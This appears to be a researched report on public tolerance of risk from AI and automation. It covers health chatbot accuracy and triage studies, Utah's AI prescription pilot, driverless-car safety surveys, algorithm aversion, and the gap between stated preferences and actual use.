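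When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The people using the models were no better at choosing what to do than people using their normal sources, and were worse at identifying conditions.

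Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested and 39% of those the users listed were correct. In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell its true information from false, but the trial gives reason to doubt that they can.

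All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The participants were also acting, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully. The trial is therefore better evidence of how conversations go wrong than of how often today's chatbots give bad advice.

Tests of more recent systems have mostly used written cases without real users. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study of ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched the tool in January 2026, and about 40 million people were using it daily within weeks. Researchers ran 60 scenarios in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's race or lack of insurance. The tool recommended care that was too slow in more than half of the emergencies. Its suicide alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described a plan for self-harm. It was too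 cautious in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

The emergency figure is less reliable than it sounds. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that it rests on four of the 60 scenarios, two about asthma attacks and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The study that produced the figure also made the tool choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team gave one version of each scenario to six other leading models, which recommended care that was too slow in 17% of their answers. All of those errors came from one asthma scenario.

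When the models answered patient-style versions of those four emergencies in their own words, the error rate rose to 50%. But all the answers scored as errors advised the patient to seek care the same day, which was counted as too slow. Many answers also told the patient to check for particular signs and act faster if they appeared. The safety of such advice depends on whether the patient checks, which a single-message test can't measure.

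*CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on cases that reveal information gradually. The models often treated urgent cases as non-urgent and sent people to a doctor when self-care would have been enough. They also tended to give advice when they should have asked for more information, which is a serious weakness if real users leave out relevant details. On this evidence, chatbots still fall short of the 95% sensitivity that Swedish physicians wanted from chest pain triage, and further short of the 100% that the public wanted.

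### Do patients know when their doctors use AI?

Some people receive AI-assisted care without choosing it. The introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) reports that 25% of general practitioners in the UK used generative AI in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. They used general tools that were neither designed nor approved for medicine. In Sweden, just over 70% of physicians had tried chatbots, but few used them to make clinical decisions, which fits the high standards they set in the survey.

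Employers may not know about this use either. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* examines physicians' unauthorized use of AI tools. In the European Union, AI tools must pass an assessment before doctors use them clinically, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT have not passed one.

Patients can be just as unaware of approved AI. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, but Bracic and colleagues note that patients rarely learn how accurate a system is, what data it was trained on or who checked it. These features changed people's choices in the experiment. If a patient accepts a diagnosis without knowing that AI contributed to it, her choice doesn't show how much AI error she would tolerate.

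### How is Utah testing AI prescriptions?

A government can also reveal its tolerance for risk by what it permits. In October 2026, Utah added three AI pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe a treatment without a doctor's visit. It will run for one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

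*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how the state loosens its supervision in stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions afterward, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If one prescription in 200 were harmful, there would be a 61% chance of no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of none among the first 500. Even a perfect record over 500 patients would be compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6%. That uncertainty may be tolerable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but the evidence would be far too weak for heart drugs. Utah has limited the harm a mistake can do, so it can start without first proving that mistakes are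 very rare.

### What if the alternative is no care?

The Swedish questionnaire compared AI with a nurse, but some people don't have easy access to medical care. In KFF's first poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason for asking AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason.

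Suppose 50 people are having a medical emergency. Without advice, 30 of them would go to hospital and 20 would stay at home. A chatbot recognizes 80% of emergencies, whether or not the person would have gone anyway, and everyone follows its advice. It sends 16 of the 20 who would have stayed at home to hospital, but wrongly reassures six of the 30 who would have gone, so 10 people stay at home instead of 20.

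The nurse in the Swedish questionnaire would have missed only eight emergencies. The same chatbot is therefore slightly worse than the nurse for people who can reach the nurse, but much better than no advice for people who can't. To help people who have no other source of advice, it only has to recognize more than 60% of emergencies, because they would have gone to hospital by themselves in 60% of them. Below that, it would do them more harm than good.

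Lack of access to a doctor is a good reason to accept an imperfect chatbot only if the chatbot works better than a search engine and common sense. Bean and colleagues' trial came close to testing this, because the control group used whatever they had at home. People using 2024 chatbots didn't make better decisions than the control group.

Advice is also of limited use to someone who can't afford the recommended treatment. Utah's acne service, which starts at $4.99 a month, at least provides a prescription. AI can also extend scarce expertise, and a network in southern China uses it to screen ECGs. *AI-Enabled regional tele-ECG cloud platform and improving access to cardiovascular diagnosis* reports that the AI flagged only 62 of 97 acute heart attacks overall, but caught 98% of a particularly urgent type. Swedish respondents who wanted zero misses would not accept that overall rate, but a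 clinic with nobody to read its ECGs might reasonably welcome the system.

Still, this argument applies to only a minority of users. About 6% of American adults named cost as a major reason for using AI for health, compared with the 32% who used it for health at all. Many of the others could presumably have asked a doctor or nurse, so a chatbot that is merely better than nothing may not be good enough for them.

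## Why do people demand more safety from machines than from humans?

The best-supported reason people demand more safety from machines is that they trust a machine less than a human who drives equally safely. Loss of control, fear, and the sense of betrayal when a protective system causes harm may also contribute. But fear and distrust can fade with use, serious failures are rare, and the benefits are immediate, which helps explain why people use machines that fall well short of the safety they ask for in surveys.

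### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1978 survey of 30 activities and technologies, participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as how new it is and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so researchers can summarize them with a few dimensions. Paul Slovic described two in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*. Dread is high for risks that feel uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high for new risks whose effects are delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood.

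Fox-Glassman and Weber found much the same dimensions in 2013, which together accounted for 84% of the variation in the ratings. Nuclear power had been extreme on both dread and unfamiliarity in 1978. It still evoked the most dread of the 30 items but ranked only 10th for unfamiliarity, so people can get used to a technology and still dread it.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings for 1,004 risks. One dimension, close to dread, explained far more of the variation in the ratings than any other, and newness and unfamiliarity partly overlapped with it.

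That study rated artificial intelligence as a single item, so placing individual systems takes some judgment. Going by the characteristics that define each dimension, a reasonable placement is:

| System | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Low, because the driver chooses it and can take over | Medium, because the car is familiar but the software is not |
| Driverless taxi | Medium to high, because a crash can kill and the passenger cannot take over | Medium, and lower in cities where the taxis are common |
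| Chatbot | Low, because most mistakes do little harm and the user decides whether to act on an answer | High, because mistakes are hard to spot and experts cannot fully explain them |
| Advanced future AI | High, because it might harm many people who never chose to use it | High, because it does not exist yet and experts disagree about the danger |

The two systems with low dread are also the two with the most users.

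Khan (2022), in *A Multiple-Case Study Exploring Risk Perceptions and Social Acceptability of Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed residents of Hiroshima about automated cars and buses in 2017 and again in 2020, after two well-publicized demonstrations of self-driving buses. Both dread and unfamiliarity had fallen, but without a comparison city, it is hard to say how much of this came from the demonstrations. Khan also points out that information can affect dread and unfamiliarity differently. For example, telling people that hackers could take over a car may make the technology more familiar but also more frightening.

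The 2013 survey doesn't fit well with the idea that dread makes people demand more safety from a technology and use it less. Commercial aviation was among the most dreaded items, and participants thought travelers had little control over its risks. Yet those who had rated risks said on average that it could be about 1.4 times riskier and still be acceptable. The same people wanted cars, which they dreaded much less, to be nearly eight times safer. Flying is already very safe, so even a demanding passenger may be satisfied with it. Across all 30 items, the two dimensions explained 60% of the differences in perceived risk but only about a fifth of the differences in acceptable risk.

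### Control and choice

Starr thought that people accept far greater risks from activities they choose than from those they can't avoid. Choosing an activity is different from controlling it, since a bus passenger chooses the trip but can't steer. Lack of control was closely correlated with dread in the 2013 ratings, but not in those from 1978.

Even a little control can make people more willing to use an imperfect system. In experiments published in 2016, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' test scores and let them choose whether to use a statistical model that made mistakes. More people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Driver assistance similarly lets the driver correct the car. *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars* (Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which most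 people accepted features that assisted a driver who stayed in control, while fewer were comfortable with full automation.

The desire for control therefore predicts that people will demand a high level of safety from driverless cars and make more use of systems that a human supervises. But it can't fully explain why people demand more safety from machines than from humans. Shariff and colleagues asked about rides with a human driver or in a self-driving car, and Liu and colleagues did the same with taxis. The passenger isn't driving in either case, yet people still demanded more safety from the machine. A passenger can tell a human driver to slow down, but that gives them only a little control.

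People may also overestimate the control they have. The testers in Anthropic's coding study could refuse any command the agent showed them, yet most approved a clearly dangerous one.

### Trust and fear

Liu and colleagues tried to find out what lies behind the lower acceptance of machines. They asked 292 students in China and 273 in South Korea to imagine a taxi ride. Some imagined a human driver and others a self-driving car, and everyone read that the driver or car had the average safety of all human drivers. They then gave ratings from 1 to 10:

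| Average rating | China, human driver | China, self-driving | South Korea, human driver | South Korea, self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 4.0 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Willingness to ride | not asked | not asked | 6.1 | 4.6 |

The self-driving car affected people's fear more than their trust, but Liu and colleagues estimated that only trust clearly contributed to the gap in acceptability. Lower trust accounted for about two-thirds of that gap in China and two-fifths in South Korea. Fear mattered more for willingness to ride, accounting for about 1.2 points of the 1.5-point gap, compared with 0.4 for trust.

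These results suggest that distrust raises the safety people demand, while fear does more to discourage them from riding in the car. The evidence is limited because the researchers measured trust and fear without changing them, so finding the risk unacceptable may have led people to report low trust. Also, most of the Chinese students had never driven.

It is odd that trust differed at all, since everyone had read that the human and the machine were equally safe. Some participants probably didn't believe it, and such doubt can be reasonable. Suppose a company says its car has half as many crashes as a human driver. A passenger thinks there is an 80% chance that this is true and a 20% chance that the car really has five times as many crashes as a human. The number of crashes she expects, relative to a human driver, is

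(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 5) = 1.4

Suppose a company claims that its self-driving car has half as many crashes as a human driver, but a customer sees a 20% chance that it actually has five times as many. Overall, she expects 40% more crashes than with a human driver, so she has good reason to refuse the car. If the company claimed a tenth as many crashes and her doubts stayed the same, she would still expect 8% more. But if better evidence cut her doubt to 10%, the original claim would be enough, because she would then expect 5% fewer. When someone like her asks for a car that is five times as safe as a human driver, part of the demand may be a margin for claims that turn out to be wrong.

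The results of the follow-up experiment, with a taxi five times as safe as a human driver, fit this explanation. People trusted the taxi about as much as they trusted an average human driver (6.0 and 6.1). They were still clearly more afraid of the taxi (5.4 compared with 3.5), but were about equally willing to ride with either.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants could earn money for accuracy and chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Participants lost confidence in the model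 faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

Julia Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. They asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's future popularity, then offered them advice. People changed their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did.

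The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. People may start out with a good opinion of a machine and then judge it harshly for mistakes. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues concluded that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't seem to call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human.

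Algorithm aversion of this kind predicts that people will stop using a system after they see it fail. It doesn't explain as well why people demand so much from cars they have never ridden in. Shariff and colleagues call the higher demands on self-driving cars algorithm aversion, which fits the term's definition, but used this way the term describes the preference for humans without explaining it. Their participants saw no car make a mistake during the survey, though they may have read about crashes in the news.

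### Being treated as an individual

Patients may reject medical AI because they think it will treat them as an average case. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge tested this in experiments published in 2019. In one, they offered business students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do the assessment and 26% when a computer would, though the students had read that the doctor and the computer were equally accurate.

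People who saw themselves as more unusual than others were more reluctant to use medical AI. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as tailored to the patient, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. Similarly, Americans were much more willing to choose a visit in which AI diagnosed their rash if a clinician was present.

This belief would lead people to use automated systems less as well as demand more from them. The sign-up rates are unusually good evidence because the students were deciding whether to take a real test. The belief has little relevance to cars, since few passengers think they need to be driven differently from other people. It may also be weaker for chatbots, because people can describe their circumstances at length and get a response to the details.

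### Blame and betrayal

People react especially badly when something meant to protect them harms them instead. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also chose between a vaccine that failed to protect 2% of people and one that failed to protect 1% but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People were willing to choose the first, accepting nearly twice the overall chance of a bad outcome (2% rather than 1.01%) to avoid a very small chance of being harmed by the vaccine.

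A driverless taxi resembles the second vaccine because it may prevent many crashes that a human would cause, but occasionally cause one that a human would have avoided. If people give those new crashes extra weight, they will demand a large improvement before they switch. The effect should be strongest for products that companies sell as safer. Shariff and colleagues suggest that developers emphasize convenience more, partly because each crash after a promise of safety could feel like a betrayal. Driver assistance may already benefit from this, at least among buyers who see it as a way to make a commute less tiring.

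Blame could add to the demand for safer machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people to rate 26 AI systems and other entities. Participants thought AI had little capacity to plan and act, somewhere between an inanimate object and an ant. Yet they held a Tesla with Full Self-Driving about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, and more responsible than any other AI in the study. A court can't punish the car as it would a drunk driver, so people might insist that the car make fewer mistakes. This is a hypothesis, because ratings of responsibility don't measure how much safety people want.

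### Does a humbler view of one's own driving help?

Most people think they drive better than average, so correcting that belief might make them demand less safety from machines. Shariff and colleagues tested this in a May 2018 experiment. Half of the participants read a warning that people tend to overrate themselves, with examples about attractiveness, teaching and driving.

The warning lowered people's average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the level of safety they wanted from a human driver. The level of safety they wanted from self-driving cars did not change significantly, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall too.

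Overconfidence is a poor explanation for why people demand more safety from machines than from humans. Someone who thinks she is an excellent driver has the same reason to refuse a mediocre human driver as a mediocre self-driving car, so her confidence can explain a high standard for both but not a higher one for the car. The experiment suggests that people judge other human drivers partly by comparison with themselves, and judge machines differently.

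A stronger correction might work, since the average participant who read the warning still claimed to be safer than 61% of drivers. One of Uber's self-driving test cars had also killed a pedestrian two months earlier, and news of that death could have kept safety demands high whatever people thought of their own driving.

### Why do people use the systems anyway?

People notice the convenience of automation immediately. The average American spends close to an hour a day commuting, and a car that makes the journey less tiring helps from the first trip. An improvement in safety is much harder to notice. Shariff and colleagues put an American driver's lifetime chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 572, and people tend to think their own risk is lower.

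Seeing a benefit can also make a risk look smaller. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people judge something by their general feeling about it. If they like a technology, they tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in 2000 by giving people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read that its benefits were high often rated its risks lower, though they had learned nothing about the risks. Someone who likes a chatbot because it saves time may come to think it is safer for the same reason.

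Raue and colleagues surveyed 1,484 people and found that those who enjoyed ordinary driving saw more benefit in self-driving cars and trusted them more. But people with negative feelings about driving saw both more risk and more benefit, perhaps because they dread traffic in any kind of car and also have the most to gain from letting a machine drive.

Most users never experience the harm that surveys ask about. Someone who drives 30 miles on each of 250 working days covers 7,500 miles a year. At the rate Waymo estimates for human drivers in its cities, that person's chance of being in an injury crash that year is about 2.8%. If a driver assistance system doubled the danger, the chance would be about 5.5%, and more than 94% of its users would still avoid an injury crash that year. Nearly all of them could truthfully say the system had worked well for them.

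Each uneventful trip can also make the system feel less strange. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of passengers who were nervous when they first got into a self-driving car but soon relaxed, sometimes too much. In Khan's account of the Hiroshima project, residents who took a test ride in a self-driving bus expected fewer accidents afterward than they had before, though a short ride could not have shown them how safe the bus was.

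Familiarity can then lead people to rely on a system more than its performance justifies. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment in which volunteers carried out flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 82% of these when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant, apparently because they had stopped checking.

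Drivers who supervise an automated car may gradually stop watching the road. They then take on more risk without deciding to accept it, so overreliance can make people look more tolerant of risk than they are.

### Do these explanations work for chatbots?

Unfamiliarity alone is not enough to deter people from using a technology. Half of American adults use chatbots, although they are new and even experts can't fully explain how they reach their answers.

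Unfamiliar things don't always seem dangerous. In the 2013 survey by Fox-Glassman and Weber, people thought the risks of food coloring were among the least understood of the 30 items, yet gave it one of the lowest risk scores. Across the whole list, less familiar items received lower risk scores once the researchers accounted for dread. Chatbots may be similar, since their workings are mysterious but a wrong answer on a screen doesn't feel like it could kill someone.

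A chatbot user can reject one answer and accept the next, or rewrite a bad paragraph and keep the rest. Dietvorst's participants had to decide whether to rely on a model for a whole set of forecasts. This difference may be why people keep using chatbots after an obvious mistake, even though algorithm aversion seems to predict that they would leave. Chatbot use is closer to the experiments in which people could adjust the model, and used it more. Users also miss many mistakes because wrong answers look just like correct ones.

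The use of chatbots for health advice is harder to explain, because a mistake can be fatal and patients want care that fits them personally. People who plan to see a doctor anyway may feel that asking is harmless, and those who don't may think their problem is minor. These reasons are plausible, but there are so many possible mechanisms that it is easy to find one that fits any level of use.

AI agents allow a sharper test of whether control or familiarity matters more. An agent that acts without asking gives its user less control than a chatbot does, so people who care mainly about control would keep its permissions tight. If familiarity matters more, people would loosen the permissions as they gain experience. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users, which favors familiarity. But they also interrupted it more often,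 so they had not given up all control. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to learn how much of the difference comes from people loosening permissions and how much from cautious users quitting the product.

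## Can survey answers or use be taken as what people accept?

Neither survey answers nor use is enough by itself to show what people accept. Survey answers show how safe people would like a system to be, but people give up nothing by asking for more safety. Use shows that people find a system worthwhile. It also shows that they accept the risk, but only if they know about it, have a reasonable alternative and would suffer the harm themselves. Some of the gap between survey answers and use comes from comparing different people, because those who distrust a system use it much less.

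### How far do people overstate what they would pay?

A survey respondent can say that a self-driving car must be five times as safe as a human driver without having to pay for the extra safety or wait longer for the car. Economists have studied a similar problem with prices by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what people pay when the purchase is real. They call the difference hypothetical bias.

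People usually overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical, but estimates of how much vary. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies and found that hypothetical values were 21% higher than real ones on average. The bias was larger for expensive products and specialty goods. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) examined 83 comparisons, including some for public goods. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, but some much higher ratios, up to about 25, raised the mean to 2.6.

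Other reviews give higher figures. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* used 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of two. In *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019) found that the ratio of hypothetical to real willingness to pay had a simple average of 3.2 across 159 comparisons and a pooled estimate of 1.8. They caution that researchers often design the hypothetical and real surveys differently, so the hypothetical setting may not explain the whole difference.

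These ratios can't correct the safety demands in surveys about cars. Dividing "five times as safe" by 1.35 would treat a level of safety as a price. Most of those surveys didn't mention a price, so the answers could be even further from real choices. Hypothetical bias can also make people seem more tolerant of risk than they are, if they exaggerate how readily they would buy or ride in a self-driving car.

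Studies disagree on whether asking people to choose between complete packages, as in the American experiment on diagnosing rashes, produces less biased answers than asking for a number. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias with indirect methods, mainly choices between products, than with direct questions about price.

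### What else can distort the answers?

Survey respondents are asked to judge rates such as one death per 100,000 people or one per million, but most people have no practical sense of the difference. People also tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily remember an example, so a plane crash in the news can raise their estimates more than the statistics justify.

Demanding perfect safety also sounds responsible, while accepting some deaths can sound callous even when every option involves them. The form of the question affects answers too, which differed between the British survey that asked how safe self-driving vehicles should be and the one that asked which ones people would use.

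### What can surveys show that purchases cannot?

A purchase shows what someone wants for herself at a given price. A survey can also measure what she wants for other people, including those who will never buy the product.

In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) gives three reasons why mistakes about probability shouldn't disqualify the public's views. Societies respect consumers' choices of toothpaste and cars even when consumers misjudge the products. Experts have biases too. People also care about features of a risk other than the expected number of deaths, so they can get that number wrong and still have a reasonable objection.

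Her example involves 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a year. If their risks are independent, probably no more than two will die. If a single disaster could kill all of them, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that everyone does. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. Someone who cares only about their own survival should pay the same to remove either risk, but they may reasonably want their government to work harder to prevent the disaster.

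A software fault shared by every car in a fleet resembles a single disaster more than human drivers' separate mistakes do. A passenger's decision to take a ride can't show whether she is concerned about such a fault, because the decision depends mostly on her own risk. A survey can record that concern, though her answer still has no consequences for her.

Governments have disagreed about how much weight such concerns deserve. New York City banned large shipments of radioactive material from its roads in 1976, and the US Department of Transportation later overrode the ban. One study had estimated that the worst credible accident, which had odds of about one in a million, could eventually cause 1,800 cancer deaths. The department argued that the public could not judge such consequences rationally. A district court sided with the city, partly because the possible harm was so grave, but an appeals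 court reversed the decision.

### When does use show that someone accepts a risk?

For use to count as consent to a risk, the user must know roughly how large the risk is, be able to avoid it at a reasonable cost, and be the one who would suffer the harm. Few uses of automation meet all three conditions:

| Situation | Does the person know the risk? | Is there a reasonable alternative? | Who bears the harm? |
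|---|---|---|---|
| Using driver assistance | Often not | Yes, driving without it | The driver, passengers and other road users |
| Using AI at work | Sometimes | Not if the employer requires it | Often the employer, customers or patients |
| Asking a chatbot about health | Often not | Not always, if a doctor is too expensive | Mostly the user |
| Walking near automated cars | Rarely | Hardly any | The pedestrian, who gets little of the benefit |

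Driver assistance does worst on user knowledge, since many drivers overestimate what it can do. Even people sitting in an automated vehicle may not know how much it does by itself. The Policy Lab's *Will you let a robot give you a ride?* describes a shuttle pilot program in Rhode Island in which some riders were unsure how often the human attendant had to take over. A rider who didn't notice the takeovers would have credited the software with the attendant's driving.

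At work, people may be using an AI system they didn't choose, or settings their employer chose, as at Garner Health. An employee who disagreed could leave, but few people would resign over a setting in a coding tool. The Swedish physicians who use AI without permission do so by choice, but their patients would bear much of any harm.

Some people may ask AI for health advice because they can't afford a doctor. KFF found that 30% of uninsured American adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. Poor access to care could explain this gap, but age could also contribute, since uninsured people tend to be younger. The use of AI for physical health didn't differ by insurance status, so lack of access probably explains only part of the overall use of AI for health advice.

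Road traffic shows why it matters who bears the harm. In a made-up example, a driver assistance system lowers serious injuries among its owners from two to one per 100 million miles, but raises serious injuries among pedestrians and cyclists from one to three. Buyers who care only about their own safety would want the system, so it could sell well even though total serious injuries rose from three to four.

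Cost-benefit analysts often ask whether the people who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose and still be better off. Nobody has to pay the compensation, so a system can pass this test without the consent of the people it endangers. A law that permits the system is better evidence of consent, because the people at risk, such as pedestrians, can vote, but elections also decide many other issues.

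### What does repeated use show?

Repeated paid use is still evidence of value. If someone keeps renewing a $20 monthly subscription, the product is probably worth at least $20 a month to her, even after she allows for the harm she expects from it. This evidence is strongest when she is an experienced user, could easily cancel and pays with her own money.

People learn much more from experience about common problems than about rare ones. Suppose a woman takes 200 driverless taxi rides of five miles each. At Waymo's published rate, the chance of an injury crash over those 1,000 miles is about 0.07%. If the cars were 10 times as dangerous, the chance would be about 0.7%, and she would almost certainly notice no difference. But if she asked a chatbot 200 questions and it got one in 20 wrong, she would get about 10 wrong answers and have a fair chance of spotting some.

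Her continued use of the taxi is therefore strong evidence of whether she accepts its prices, waiting times and odd routes, but very weak evidence of how much crash risk she would accept. Her continued use of the chatbot is better evidence that she tolerates its ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show that she would tolerate a rare answer that put her in hospital.

### How much of the gap comes from comparing different people?

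National polls combine users with a much larger group of non-users. Bishop reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, while only 5% of those who had never tried it felt the same. Riders made up 5% of adults and non-riders 93%, so the national share is

(0.05 × 40%) + (0.93 × 5%) ≈ 7%.

Non-riders largely determine this result, so it is misleading to compare the 7% with Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides as if both numbers came from the same people.

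Trust in health chatbots is similarly divided between users and non-users. KFF found that 69% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. About 29% of adults were users, so roughly a third of all adults trusted it.

Some people use systems they distrust. The 31% of health users who didn't express that much trust make up about 9% of all adults. Most people who had ridden in a driverless car also said they would be less than very comfortable in one, though some may have tried it once and decided not to again.

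As with chatbots, people who are already comfortable with driverless cars may be more likely to ride in one, or riding may make them comfortable. Either explanation could produce figures close to Pew's:

| | Comfort leads to riding | Riding leads to comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Very comfortable before anyone rode | 7% of adults | 5% of adults |
| Who rode | 30% of the very comfortable and 3% of the rest | People no more comfortable than average |
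| Effect of a ride on comfort | None | Raises the share from 5% to 40% |
| Very comfortable if every adult took a ride | 7% | 40% |

Both explanations are probably partly true, but how to interpret the surveys depends on which matters more. If riding makes people comfortable, much of the public's stated distrust may disappear as the taxis spread. If the people who ride are mainly those who were already comfortable, companies will run out of willing customers while most people remain opposed.

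Studies that question the same people before and after a ride can help show how experience changes survey answers. *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 166 people at a Florida conference on automated vehicles. Participants rode twice along a route of about 200 meters in a car built by a laboratory that some of the researchers belonged to. The number who agreed that the technology was safe rose from 72 to 131, mostly because people who had been neutral came to agree. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) found that the attitudes of 27 people also improved after a ride on a public road in a car with driver assistance.

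Existing differences between riders and non-riders can't explain these changes, because each study compared people with themselves. But the participants were willing to ride, the samples were small or unusual, and neither study chose at random who got a ride. Some people may also have answered more favorably to be polite to their hosts. A lottery for free rides would be more convincing, especially if researchers compared winners with losers months later and checked who was paying for rides.

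Following people over time can also reveal changes that a general question about trust misses. *Safety Nudges* (2026) showed chatbot users warnings about risks and compared their answers across two phases. Participants came to see the chatbot as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots didn't change. Afterward, 27 of 45 said they were more cautious, checked more or trusted responses less even when the warnings were off.

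### Why would people use something they wish nobody used?

A person can prefer a world without a product and still have good reason to use it once everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then together with the other participating students at their university.

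The researchers said they would draw a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. A student who exaggerated her price could therefore miss a payment she would have been glad to take.

| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others have offers to quit too | $39 | $37 |
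| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The same users would pay $24 for TikTok to disappear from campus, so the $55 does not show that TikTok makes them better off, though economists would normally read it that way. Adding the two figures implies that being off TikTok while everyone else is on it feels about $79 worse than having no TikTok at all. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to quit.

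The students wanted to keep navigation apps, so a general dislike of technology can't explain the result. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying on the platforms. The experiment's main weakness is that only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to join the study, and they may have been unusually keen to quit.

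*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with AI. The researchers asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to an AI model for their child's education. Parents offered over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than when 20% did.

Some parents also read about a field experiment in which students who had studied with AI scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning, and 57% of them preferred a world where no students used AI, compared with 44% of parents who hadn't read about the harm. But they offered just as much for the subscription, so the warning's effect would not have shown up in sales figures.

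Parents had reasons besides fear of falling behind to let their children use AI. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* reports that 20% of the parents who supported a ban but allowed AI use mentioned this fear. More than 70% of parents said AI would help their children in the short run.

People may keep using a product even after it is banned. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that teenagers wanted two out of three of their peers to comply before complying themselves. Compliance later fell to about 5%. A teenager who breaks such a ban may still prefer that everyone obey it.

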